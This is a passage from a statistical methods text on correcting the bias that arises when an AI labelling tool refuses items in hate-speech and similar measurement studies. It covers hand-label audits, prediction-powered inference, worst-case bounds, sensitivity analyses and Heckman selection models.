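An audit of refusals does not correct wrong labels on the posts that the tool answered. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's labels with human ones on 7,838 texts written by language models and found that they matched 86.4% of the time. The model labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and failed to flag 299 hateful ones, so it would overstate the prevalence of hate by 5.7 percentage points. This is larger than the 4.8-point error from refusals in the 10,000-post example.

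Suppose the tool in that example also misses 10% of the 1,400 hateful posts it answers and wrongly flags 5% of the 7,840 harmless ones. It then labels 1,652 posts as hateful. Adding the 600 from the audit gives an estimate of 22.5%, which is now too high.

The remedy is to hand-label some answered posts too. In a random sample of 400, people would find about 17 false alarms and 6 misses, a net excess of 11. Scaled up to all 9,240 answered posts, the excess is about 254, so the estimate is again (1,652 − 254 + 600)/10,000 = 20.0%. The standard error rises to 1.1 points, almost all of it from the answered posts, so further hand labels should go to those posts.

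### Combining human and model labels

Survey statisticians call this kind of design two-phase sampling. The tool processes every post in the first phase, and people label a subset in the second. Let $H_i$ be 1 if people label post $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $\pi_i$ be the chance of selection that the researcher gave it, and let $N$ be the number of posts, including refused ones. The simplest estimator uses inverse-probability weights:

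$$\hat\theta_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{H_i}{\pi_i}\,Y_i$$

Each hand-labelled post stands for $1/\pi_i$ posts. In the example, each hand-labelled post that the tool refused stands for 3.8 posts (760/200), and each one it answered stands for 23.1 (9,240/400). The human labellers find 158 hateful posts among the 200 refused and about 61 among the 400 answered, so the estimate is (158 × 3.8 + 61 × 23.1)/10,000, or 20.1%. Its standard error is about 1.6 points because the estimate doesn't use the tool's labels.

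Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, add those labels back. Their method, design-based supervised learning, predicts the human label $\hat g_i$ for every post from the tool's output and other recorded features, then corrects the predictions with the hand labels:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DSL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat g_i + \frac{H_i}{\pi_i}\bigl(Y_i - \hat g_i\bigr)\right]$$

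A refused post has no tool label, but the analyst can treat "refused" as a third output alongside "hateful" and "harmless". In the example, the standard error falls from 1.6 to 1.1 points.

The formula has the same form as the doubly robust estimator of counterfactual accuracy. Its advantage is that the researcher sets each post's chance of being hand-labelled and so knows it, whereas the analyst had to estimate each question's chance of being answered. The method needs no theory of why the tool refuses, and it works even when the refusals are missing not at random (MNAR).

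Egami and colleagues tested it on existing datasets with 100 hand labels each. On a toxicity task, an older model's labels alone gave shares off by 34.8 points. The corrected estimates had almost no bias, and their 95% intervals contained the truth 94.8% of the time. But their typical error was 4.9 points, hardly better than the 5.0 from the hand labels alone, because such poor model labels contain little information. On a misinformation task where the model was 77.6% accurate, the typical error fell from 5.0 points to 4.3.

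Prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, is a close relative. It averages the model's predictions $f$ over the $N_u$ posts without hand labels and subtracts the average error on the $n$ posts with them:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{j=1}^{N_u} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f_i - Y_i\bigr)$$

This basic version assumes that the hand-labelled posts and the rest come from the same distribution. In the example they don't, because people label 26% of the refused posts and 4% of the answered ones. The analyst can instead apply the formula separately to refused and answered posts, then weight the results by 7.6% and 92.4%. For refused posts, any fixed guess can serve as the prediction. Suppose the guess is that all of them are hateful. In the audit, people find that 42 of the 200 posts they check are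 not, which lowers the estimated share to 79%. It is therefore harmless to start by treating refusals as hateful, as long as people check a sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning such studies.

None of these estimators repairs refusal bias if people label only answered posts, because refused posts then have no chance of being selected, which violates positivity. In the original example, the tool labelled every answered post correctly, so people could check all 9,240 and find no errors. The correction would be zero, so the estimate would stay at 15.2%, and the paper could truthfully report a perfect validation result. This mistake is easy to make because validation scripts often draw their samples from the file of finished labels, which doesn't include refused posts.

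A milder form of such selection also causes bias. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) took housing data with every price known and made expensive homes two, five or ten times more likely to enter the labelled sample. Every method they tried gave biased results, including an ordinary analysis of the labelled homes alone, and the bias generally grew with the imbalance.

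Using the same hand labels to train a prediction model and to correct its results can also make the intervals around estimates unreliable. When Song and colleagues trained their model partly on the labels they later used for the correction, intervals meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so only about half the time for three of four coefficients in the worst case. A researcher who uses audit labels to improve a prompt should therefore correct the results with labels from other posts. Egami and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the hand-labelled posts into five parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other four.

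With very few hand labels, their plain average may be the better choice. Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that tunes how heavily to weight the predictions, can do worse than that average because it has to estimate the weight from the same few labels.

### Filter settings and authorised access

Labels from the original tool are easier to analyse than a mixture from several sources, so it is worth checking whether the provider lets developers adjust its safety filters. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, developers can adjust Gemini's filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. They cannot switch off its core protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

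There may be little left to adjust in newer models, since Google's *Safety and content filters* lists "OFF" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later. Remaining blocks may come from the fixed filters, which Google says also cover personally identifiable information. A dataset of real posts could therefore lose those that contain names or phone numbers, which harassers often publish.

Setting the filter to "OFF" also stops it from returning metadata such as severity ratings, which would be useful recorded variables in an analysis that assumes refusals are missing at random (MAR). A separate setting, "BLOCK_NONE", also removes the blocking, and a few trial calls would show whether it still returns the ratings.

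Other providers require permission. For the models it sells through Azure, Microsoft offers modified filters only to customers who apply and who are either managed by its account teams or part of an eligible programme. Anthropic has a programme for verified life-science organisations, to which Huang and colleagues applied. Researchers should apply before they collect data, since approval may take time or never come. Even with approval, loosening a filter does not remove refusals that the model learned in training.

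New settings can also change how the tool labels posts it had already labeled. The researcher should rerun a few hundred of those posts and, if the labels differ noticeably, relabel the whole dataset under the new settings.

### Repeated requests

Asking again takes little effort and recovers labels lost to timeouts and chance refusals, but it does not recover every label. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, logged three attempts at each of six questions that Claude Fable 5 left blank. The records don't include a reason for the blanks.

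Repeating a request until the model returns a label can also select the wrong label. Suppose a model calls a post hateful in 70% of runs and harmless in 30%, and an output filter blocks 90% of the hateful verdicts and 10% of the harmless ones. Then 7% of all runs return "hateful" and 27% return "harmless", so the first label the researcher receives is "harmless" 79% of the time. Taking the most common label over many attempts would give the same wrong answer.

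The filter may change before refused items are retried. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, a forum post from January 2026, an Azure customer reported that inputs once blocked as high severity were now passing with low-severity warnings, even though they had changed no settings. If that happens during a study, the recovered labels come from a different system than the earlier ones, and the researcher should rerun some earlier posts.

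A model may answer once the sensitive part of an item is removed, but its answer may not apply to the original item. To find out what had triggered the refusals, Selvanayagam and Kurti resubmitted the 144 refused memes as images without their text, and GPT-4o mini accepted 72. Those answers could not serve as labels for the full memes, because a meme's meaning can depend on its text and image together. In their example, the line "love the way you smell today" becomes hateful only when it accompanies a picture of a skunk.

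### Labels from a second model

Another model will often accept what the first one refused. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the biologists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four open-weight models, which anyone can download, all answered for between $0.04 and $0.99. Quick graded those answers at 60% to 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. The test shows that a cheap fallback is available, but a single question is little evidence of how accurate it would be on others.

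The provider's fallback model may not have supplied the missing labels. Okonkwo and colleagues found that all 1,945 of their refused items still listed Fable 5 as the responding model, not the fallback, Opus 4.8.

The larger problem is that two good models make different mistakes. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that pairs of leading models disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They also simulated a drug study in which the true effect on adverse reactions was 1.0 on a logistic scale. Labels from a model that was 93.6% accurate but missed reactions mainly among treated patients produced an estimate of 0.37. Labels from a model that was 93.8% accurate but missed them mainly among untreated patients produced 1.43. A model that was only 85% accurate but made its errors at random came closer than either, at 0.62.

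The same thing happened with real data when Yang and Wang had eight models replace the human coders in a study of Russian television news. Two of the models reversed the study's main finding, that the broadcasts linked officials with good economic news more than with bad. These tests did not involve refused items, where models might disagree more or less than usual.

The two-group example shows how a fallback can affect a comparison. The true prevalence is 20% in both groups, and a second model now labels the posts that the first one refused. In both fallback rows, the second model wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts.

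| Treatment of the refused posts | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 13.3% | 17.0% | −3.7 points |
| Second model misses 25% of hateful posts in both groups | 18.2% | 19.2% | −1.0 point |
| Second model misses 10% in group A and 40% in group B | 19.4% | 18.6% | +0.8 points |

The fallback brings every figure closer to 20%. But even if the second model treats the two groups identically, a false gap of one point remains, because the model labels more of group A's posts and so its errors affect that group's figure more. If its errors also differ by group, the gap can reverse.

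If the second model accepts every post, it may be better to use it to label the whole dataset. Suppose 20% of the posts in each of two groups are hateful. A model that misses 25% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would report 23% for both groups, which is too high but correctly shows no difference between them.

An audit can also correct the fallback labels by treating them as predictions, but including them doesn't always make the estimate more precise. With those error rates, combining 200 hand labels with the second model's labels gives a standard error of 0.20 points on the overall prevalence, compared with 0.19 for the hand labels alone.

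Fallback captions raise the same issue. Abaskohi and colleagues used LLaVA to caption memes that GPT-4 declined to describe. They also compared classifiers trained with each model's captions, and their best classifier scored 71.1 with GPT-4's captions and 67.2 with LLaVA's.

A second model is more useful as a quick check on what the first one removed. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to check 500 TikTok comments that a Llama model had screened out as unrelated to immigration. GPT-5.2 found no relevant ones. If it made no mistakes, that would put the share of wrongly discarded comments below about 0.6%. The paper acknowledges that human labels would be stronger evidence, since both models could miss the same comments.

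### The people who do the labelling

An audit exposes people to the material the tool refused to process. In the 10,000-post example, someone who labels 200 refused posts reads 158 hateful ones, compared with about 30 in a random sample of 200 answered posts. Refused images may show corpses and injuries. Such work can cause serious harm. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said their work had damaged their mental health.

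This is a good reason to calculate the sample size carefully. In the example, narrowing the margin of error from 1 point to 0.5 requires labeling 120 more refused posts, and having two people label each post doubles the exposure. Having a second person label a random quarter of the sample may be enough to measure agreement. If a suitable corpus already has human labels, running the tool on it requires no new exposure.

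Annotators should know what they will see before they agree to the work, and be able to stop without losing pay. Short sessions and access to counselling can reduce the strain, as can showing images small, blurred or in black and white until the annotator chooses otherwise. Mixing refused posts with answered ones gives annotators some relief. It also improves the data by hiding which posts a tool refused, since annotators who know may expect those posts to be hateful.

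Annotators sometimes skip items, and are most likely to skip the worst ones. The audit is then missing data for much the same reason as the original dataset. The researcher should record each skip and may offer the item to a specialist who has agreed to handle such material, but should not pressure anyone to finish.

Some refused items should never enter an audit. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in many countries, even for research, so a team that suspects a dataset contains them should stop, take legal advice and report them to the responsible authority. Those items will stay unlabelled, so the team can only calculate bounds on how much they might change the result.

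## Setting bounds and running a sensitivity analysis

The answered items limit what the full result could be, even if nobody can label the refused ones. In the 10,000-post example, the tool labelled 1,400 posts as hateful and refused 760. The prevalence is 14.0% if none of the refused posts are hateful and 21.6% if all of them are. The true figure must lie between these two, whatever made the tool refuse.

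### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski built a general theory on this reasoning. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, splits the prevalence into an answered and a refused part:

$$P(Y{=}1) = P(Y{=}1 \mid R{=}1)\,P(R{=}1) + P(Y{=}1 \mid R{=}0)\,P(R{=}0)$$

As before, the only unknown term is $P(Y{=}1 \mid R{=}0)$, the hateful share of the refused posts. That share cannot be below 0 or above 1, and putting in those two values gives the worst-case bounds:

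$$P(Y{=}1 \mid R{=}1)\,P(R{=}1) \;\le\; P(Y{=}1) \;\le\; P(Y{=}1 \mid R{=}1)\,P(R{=}1) + P(R{=}0)$$

The upper bound minus the lower bound is $P(R{=}0)$, the refusal rate, so collecting more posts does not narrow the range.

The usefulness of the bounds therefore depends almost entirely on coverage. Vals AI's results give very wide bounds on Claude Fable 5.1's own accuracy on SRE Bench but fairly narrow ones on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where far fewer tasks involved a fallback. Opinion polls can give even wider bounds. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a US presidential poll from the summer of 2024 in which pollsters got answers from about 1.4% of the voters they tried to reach.

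| Data | Share without a usable result | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 posts, share hateful | 7.6% | 14.0% to 21.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, accuracy | 8.6% | 79.0% to 87.6% |
| SRE Bench, accuracy | 74.4% | 10.7% to 85.1% |
| 2024 poll, support for Donald Trump | 98.6% | 0.8% to 99.4% |

If a study needs a single number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the middle of the range, because it has the smallest possible worst error. For the 10,000 posts this is 17.8%, which cannot be wrong by more than 3.8 points, whereas the complete-case figure of 15.2% could be 6.4 points too low. If the posts are a sample from a larger platform, sampling error adds to this. With $n$ answered posts, the largest typical error (the root mean square error) of the midpoint is

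$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{P(R{=}1)^2}{n} + P(R{=}0)^2}$$

With 9,240 answers it comes to 3.83 points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the refusals.

The same method works for ratings if the scale has a top and a bottom. On a nine-point scale, a model that blocks 8.4% of the pictures leaves the mean rating uncertain by 8 × 0.084, or 0.67 points. The mean of a quantity with no upper limit, such as the number of deaths in a news report, has no worst-case upper bound, but the median still has bounds. If a tool refuses 7.6% of the reports, the median for all of them lies between the 45.9th and 54.1st percentiles of the answered ones.

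### Bounds on a difference between groups

For group $g$, let $h_g$ be the share of all its posts that the tool labelled hateful, and let $r_g$ be the share it refused. The group's true prevalence $p_g$ lies between $h_g$ and $h_g + r_g$. The difference between groups A and B is smallest when none of A's refused posts are hateful and all of B's are, and largest in the opposite case:

$$h_A - (h_B + r_B) \;\le\; p_A - p_B \;\le\; (h_A + r_A) - h_B$$

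In the two-group example, the prevalence is between 12.0% and 21.6% for group A and between 16.0% and 21.6% for group B, so the difference (A minus B) could be from −9.6 to +5.6 points. In the complete-case analysis, group A appeared to attract 3.7 points less hate, but we cannot tell from the labels alone which group attracts more. The range for the difference is 15.2 points wide, the sum of the two refusal rates, so comparing groups requires better coverage than estimating prevalence in one group.

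Wide bounds can still show which group has the higher prevalence when the groups are far enough apart, as *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) notes about household surveys. If the tool had labelled 1,100 posts about group B as hateful instead of 800, B's lower bound would be 22.0%. That is above A's upper bound, so B would have the higher prevalence whatever the refused posts contained.

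### Worst-case bounds in AI studies

Few AI researchers have used these methods on refusals. Bellibatlu and colleagues did so for the version of Claude Sonnet that declined about a quarter of their COVID-19 comparisons. They measured how often a judge gives the same verdict when the wording of its instructions changes. Refusals left 130 of 500 pairs of verdicts without a result, so Sonnet's consistency score could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746.

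That range is wide, but it still puts Sonnet last on this task. The lowest score among the other twenty-four judges was 0.838, which is higher than Sonnet's would be even if it had been perfectly consistent on every missing pair. Refusals therefore cannot explain its position, though unreadable outputs can account for part of it, because the score counts them as disagreements.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) put bounds on the difference between two conditions. Nine models predicted how 430 real people had answered survey questions, and the study tested whether extra information about a person made the predictions better or worse. For each missing or invalid model answer, the bounds let the prediction error take any value from 0 to 1. In 256 of 270 comparisons, the direction of the change was the same whatever those values were. Allowing for sampling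 error as well had a larger effect. Of the 117 comparisons whose ordinary confidence intervals had excluded zero, 15 became inconclusive. The study pooled all missing and invalid answers, so it does not show how much of this uncertainty was due to safety refusals.

A weaker check is to fill in one plausible value and rerun the analysis. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, drops refusals and then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question. In the 10,000-post example, the most common label is "harmless", so this method would give 14.0%. Both this and the 15.2% from dropping refusals are far below the true 20%, so their similarity would be falsely reassuring.

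No published study seems to have run a pattern-mixture or tipping-point analysis, the methods described below, on data lost to AI refusals. *RAW* comes closest by estimating how many mislabelled refusals would reverse a result. But it studies the effects of refusals, and its outcomes are not missing.

### When the answered labels may be wrong

Worst-case bounds assume that the tool's labels are correct. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) derives bounds for labels that may be wrong. It proves that without some outside information about error rates, the true prevalence could be anything from 0% to 100%. Adding more models does not help, even if they all agree, because they may make the same mistakes.

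Hand-labelled data can supply the missing information. Suppose the tool flags a share $w$ of the answered posts as hateful. If it catches at least a share $a$ of the hateful posts and correctly clears at least a share $b$ of the harmless ones, the true hateful share of the answered posts lies between

$$\frac{w+b-1}{b} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{w}{a}$$

In the earlier example with labelling errors, the tool flagged 1,652 of the 9,240 answered posts. If $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 95%, between 1,253 and 1,836 of the answered posts are actually hateful. The overall prevalence is then at least 12.5%, if none of the 760 refused posts are hateful, and at most 26.0%, if all of them are. Refusals account for 7.6 points of that 13.4-point range, and labelling errors account for the rest.

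### Narrowing the range with assumptions

A researcher can narrow the range by assuming something about the refused posts. But the more the researcher assumes, the less credible the result is, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

| Assumption about the 760 refused posts | Prevalence in all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0% to 21.6% |
| At least as likely to be hateful as the answered posts | 15.2% to 21.6% |
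| Between 50% and 90% are hateful | 17.8% to 20.8% |
| Exactly as likely to be hateful as the answered posts | 15.2% |

The last assumption gives the most precise answer and is the only one in the table that excludes the true value. The second is easy to defend for a hate speech filter, but it removes only 1.2 points of uncertainty.

Recording more features of each post can narrow the bounds when those features support different assumptions for different posts. Suppose 500 of the refused posts contain slurs and 260 do not. If 70% to 100% of the posts with slurs and 30% to 90% of those without are hateful, the overall prevalence is between 18.3% and 21.3%. The features do not narrow the bounds by themselves, and Dominitz and Manski show that weighting by such features is useless when nothing is known about the people who did not respond.

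Outside evidence about the prevalence can also narrow the bounds. If an earlier study with human coders put it between 18% and 25%, the overlap with the worst-case bounds is 18.0% to 21.6%. Unlike an assumption about the refused posts, the assumption that the earlier range applies here can be tested against the bounds. If the earlier study had found 10% to 12%, there would be no overlap, so either the posts differ between the two studies or one set of labels is wrong.

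*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes tightening bounds with information that language models extract from text. This seems well suited to refusals because the researcher still has the text of every refused post, but the method builds on the idea of a shadow variable. Such a variable is related to the missing label but, among posts that would get the same label, unrelated to whether the label is missing. A second model's label may not qualify, because the words that make one model refuse a harmless post could also make another call it hateful.

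### Varying how far refused posts differ

The researcher can try a range of assumptions, rather than choosing one, and see how the result changes. A pattern-mixture analysis treats answered and refused posts as two groups with different distributions and combines them in their known proportions. The statistician Roderick Little developed the approach in the 1990s, building on earlier work by Rubin. The researcher uses a single number, the sensitivity parameter, to specify how far apart the two groups are.

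For a yes-or-no label, a convenient parameter is the odds of being hateful among refused posts divided by the odds among answered posts. Call this ratio $\delta$, and let $o$ be the odds among answered posts, here 1,400/7,840 = 0.179. The hateful share of the refused posts is then

$$q(\delta) = \frac{\delta o}{1+\delta o}$$

and the overall prevalence is $0.14 + 0.076\,q(\delta)$.

| Ratio of odds, $\delta$ | Refused posts that are hateful | Overall prevalence |
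|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 47.2% | 17.6% |
| 21 (the true value) | 78.9% | 20.0% |
| Infinity | 100% | 21.6% |

A ratio of 1 gives the complete-case result. If the analyst applies the ratio separately to each group of posts that share the same recorded features, a ratio of 1 corresponds to missing at random (MAR) and any other value to missing not at random (MNAR). Ratios of zero and infinity give the worst-case bounds.

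Medical researchers use the same parameter for patients who drop out of trials. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, prefer odds to probabilities because multiplying odds can never produce an impossible result. If refused posts were seven times as likely to be hateful as answered ones, 106% of them would be hateful, but if their odds of being hateful were seven times as high, the figure would be 56%. For ratings, *How robust are findings of pairwise and network meta-analysis* uses the difference between the mean of the missing ratings and the mean of the observed ones. If a model blocks 8.4% of pictures and viewers rate those pictures two points higher on average than the others, the mean for all pictures is 0.17 points above the mean for the unblocked ones.

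It would be a mistake to fill in the 760 missing labels and then calculate a confidence interval as if people had supplied them. Higgins and colleagues warn that this makes the interval too narrow, because it treats guesses as data.

### Tipping points

A tipping-point analysis calculates how different the refused items would have to be from the answered ones to overturn a study's conclusion. Suppose a report says that fewer than 18% of the posts are hateful. This is false if at least 400 of the 760 refused posts are hateful, which would mean that the odds of refusal were at least 6.2 times as high for hateful posts as for other posts. A reader who thinks a hate speech filter is at least that selective should reject the claim. If the report had said "fewer than a quarter", the claim would hold at any ratio, because the share would be only 21.6% even if every refused post were hateful.

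A comparison needs a separate ratio for each group. In the two-group example, group A seems to attract less hate, but the gap comes entirely from refusals, because the tool is more selective with posts about group A. An analyst who used the same ratio for both groups might wrongly conclude that the finding is completely robust, since no shared ratio, however large, makes the gap disappear.

| Ratio for group B | Ratio for group A at which the gap disappears |
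|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 16.1 |
| 12.3 (the true value) | 32.7 (the true value) |
| 20 | 50.4 |

The gap can close only if the ratio for group A is at least 2.3 times the ratio for group B. A researcher can investigate whether it is, for example by checking whether the posts about group A are more severe.

*Ovulation triggers in unassisted reproduction, an old question still unanswered*, a review of trials of a fertility treatment, also found that the result changed more when the ratios differed between arms. The main analysis was inconclusive, with an odds ratio for pregnancy of 1.23 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.66). Setting the sensitivity parameter to 2 in both arms, or to 0.5 in both, hardly changed this. Setting it to 2 for treated women and 0.5 for the other women raised the odds ratio to 1.47 (1.27 to 1.69), which would be clear evidence of a benefit.

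Some findings hold under almost any assumption about the missing data. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed 17 trials of the schizophrenia drug haloperidol, two of which lacked outcomes for 41% and 50% of their patients. Among patients with recorded outcomes, those on the drug were 1.57 times as likely to improve as those on placebo. The benefit disappeared only in the scenario where every missing patient on haloperidol failed to improve and every missing patient on placebo improved. Few doctors would believe that, so the missing data are a poor reason to doubt that the drug works.

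### Where plausible values come from

The answered posts contain no information about the ratio. *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis* recommends asking experts for likely values. An expert can probably estimate how many of 100 refused posts would be hateful more easily than a ratio of odds, and the analyst can convert that count into the ratio.

Ranges borrowed from medicine may be much too narrow. The fertility review used ratios of 0.5 and 2, based on expert opinion about its trials. In the 10,000-post example, those ratios give a prevalence of 14.6% to 16.0%, below the true 20%. Patients leave trials for many reasons, some with little connection to their health, while safety refusals probably correlate much more strongly with the label. It is therefore reasonable to consider ratios of 10 or 20 for refusals.

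Researchers can do better than expert opinion because the same ratio has a second definition. *An empirical comparison of Bayesian modelling strategies for missing binary outcome data* gives it as the odds that an outcome is missing when the event occurred, divided by the odds that it is missing when the event did not. For refusals, this is the odds of refusal for hateful posts divided by the odds for harmless ones. In the example, the tool refuses 30% of hateful posts and 2% of harmless ones, so the ratio is (0.30/0.70)/(0.02/0.98), which is again 21.

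A researcher can estimate this odds ratio from a corpus that already has human labels, even if hate is much more common there than in the study. Suppose the researcher runs the tool on 300 hateful and 300 harmless posts from the corpus, and it refuses 90 of the hateful posts and 6 of the harmless ones. The estimated odds ratio is 21, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 49. Putting those limits into the formula gives a prevalence between 18.7% and 20.8%. This narrows the range from 7.6 points to 2.1, and nobody has to read a refused post from the study. The estimate will be off if the tool treats posts in the corpus differently from posts in the study, for instance because the corpus contains milder hate. An audit sample avoids that problem when people can safely label one.

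Reasons for refusal can also help set the bounds. Higgins and colleagues counted patients who left because the drug was not working as "no improvement", and treated those who left for administrative reasons like the patients who stayed. Some filters report a category for each block, so a similar approach is possible. Suppose the filter blocked 60 of the 760 posts because they contained phone numbers. A ratio of 1 might be reasonable for those, with a range of 10 to 50 for the other 700. The prevalence would then be between 18.6% and 20.4%.

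### Can analysts choose the answer they want?

This approach lets analysts pick assumptions that produce the figure they want, such as a ratio of 50 for a high figure or 1 for a low one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy" and lists it among the bad habits of policy research.

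But dropping the refusals also means choosing a ratio, because it implicitly sets the ratio to 1. Qu and colleagues did this when they simulated safety refusals as missing completely at random (MCAR). Readers can at least criticise a stated ratio. Analysts can also limit their own freedom by fixing the range before they see the results and reporting all of it, not just a favourite point. A tipping-point analysis leaves even more to the reader, since the analyst reports only the threshold. Clinical researchers have faced the same problem for longer. In 2010, a panel of the US National Research Council recommended that trial reports always include an analysis of how far the findings depend on assumptions about missing data.

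Others object that worst-case bounds are often too wide to be worth reporting. The survey statistician William Cochran considered them in the 1950s and abandoned them for this reason. Manski replies that findings based on weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those that need strong ones invite dispute. The bounds are narrow enough to be informative for a dataset with 7.6% refusals, but not for SRE Bench, where the right conclusion is that the test did not measure the model's own accuracy.

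Readers can calculate the bounds and try other ratios if the researcher publishes, for each group, the number of items, the number refused and the number with each label.

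## Correcting with a Heckman selection model

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst must assume how much refused items differ from answered ones. In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a way to estimate this difference from the data. A classic application is estimating wages, which researchers can observe only for people who work. If people who could earn little are less likely to take a job, the average wage of workers overstates what the whole population could earn. Heckman's method jointly models who works and what they earn, and researchers could model an AI tool's refusals and labels in the same way.

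### Two equations and a correction term

Suppose a model rates pictures and refuses some of them. Heckman's method uses one equation for whether picture $i$ gets a rating and another for the rating itself:

$$R_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ X_i\gamma + Z_i\alpha + u_i > 0, \ \text{ otherwise } R_i = 0$$

$$Y_i = X_i\beta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ contains the picture's recorded features, and $Z_i$ is a selection variable, which changes the chance of refusal but has no other effect on the rating. The error $u_i$ covers everything else that makes an answer more likely, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that raises the rating.

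Heckman assumed that the two errors follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. $u_i$ has variance 1 and $\varepsilon_i$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\rho$ is zero, the refusals are missing at random (MAR). If $\rho$ is negative, the model more often refuses pictures that would rate higher than their features suggest, so the refusals are missing not at random (MNAR).

To find the resulting bias, write $k_i$ for $X_i\gamma + Z_i\alpha$. The model answers when $u_i$ is greater than $-k_i$, so the mean rating of answered pictures is

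$$E[Y_i \mid X_i, Z_i, R_i=1] = X_i\beta + E[\varepsilon_i \mid u_i > -k_i]$$

Because the errors are jointly normal, $\varepsilon_i$ equals $\rho\sigma u_i$ plus a part unrelated to $u_i$, and that part averages zero. It remains to find the mean of $u_i$ above the cutoff. Let $\phi$ be the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. Since the derivative of $-\phi(u)$ is $u\phi(u)$,

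$$E[u_i \mid u_i > -k_i] = \frac{1}{\Phi(k_i)}\int_{-k_i}^{\infty} u\,\phi(u)\,du = \frac{\phi(k_i)}{\Phi(k_i)} = \lambda(k_i)$$

Statisticians call $\lambda$ the inverse Mills ratio. The mean rating of answered pictures is therefore $X_i\beta + \rho\sigma\lambda(k_i)$.

For example, if $\rho$ is −0.5 and $\sigma$ is 2 points, then where the model answers 98% of similar pictures, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the answered ratings are on average 0.05 points too low. They are 0.50 points too low where it answers 70%, and 0.80 points too low where it answers half. *Relaxing monotonicity in endogenous selection models and application to surveys* (2020) calls this a missing regressor problem, because an ordinary regression on the answered pictures leaves out $\lambda$.

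*Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) describes two common ways to fit the model. In Heckman's two-step method, the analyst first fits a probit regression to all the pictures, answered and refused. This regression uses the normal distribution to model the probability that a picture is answered, and it gives an estimate of $k_i$, and so of $\lambda(k_i)$, for each picture. The analyst then regresses the ratings of the answered pictures on their features and $\lambda$. The coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates $\rho\sigma$, and averaging $X_i\beta$ over all the pictures gives the corrected mean.

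The alternative is maximum likelihood, which fits both equations at once by finding the values that make the observed answers and refusals most probable. It is usually more precise if the errors are normal.

### The version for yes-or-no labels

A hate speech label has only two values, so the second equation needs a hidden score as well. A post counts as hateful if $b_i + \varepsilon_i$ is above zero, where $b_i$ stands for $X_i\beta$ and $\varepsilon_i$ has a variance of 1. Writing $\Phi_2$ for the cumulative distribution of two normal variables with correlation $\rho$, the three possible outcomes have these probabilities:

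| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Answered and hateful | $\Phi_2(k_i, b_i; \rho)$ |
| Answered and harmless | $\Phi(k_i) - \Phi_2(k_i, b_i; \rho)$ |
| Refused | $1 - \Phi(k_i)$ |

Analysts normally fit this version, often called a Heckman probit, by maximum likelihood. Adding $\lambda$ to an ordinary probit regression gives only an approximation, because the derivation above assumes a linear equation for $Y$.

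Of the 10,000 posts in the dataset, the tool labelled 1,400 as hateful and 7,840 as harmless, and refused to label 760. Without recorded features or a selection variable, the model can fit these three counts exactly with any value of $\rho$, but each value implies a different prevalence of hateful posts.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Prevalence of hateful posts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 0 | 15.2% |
| −0.5 | 17.8% |
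| −0.76 | 20.0% |
| −1 | 21.6% |

The extreme values of the correlation give the worst-case bounds, and zero gives the complete-case result. The true prevalence corresponds to a correlation of about −0.76, but the counts fit the other values equally well.

### Why the model needs a selection variable

If the analyst adds recorded features, the software will usually return an estimate of $\rho$ even without a selection variable. That estimate depends on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed. Suppose the answered ratings form a bell curve with its upper side cut short. Under the normality assumption, this shape implies that the tool refused the pictures that belong there, but the same shape would appear if few pictures deserved high ratings.

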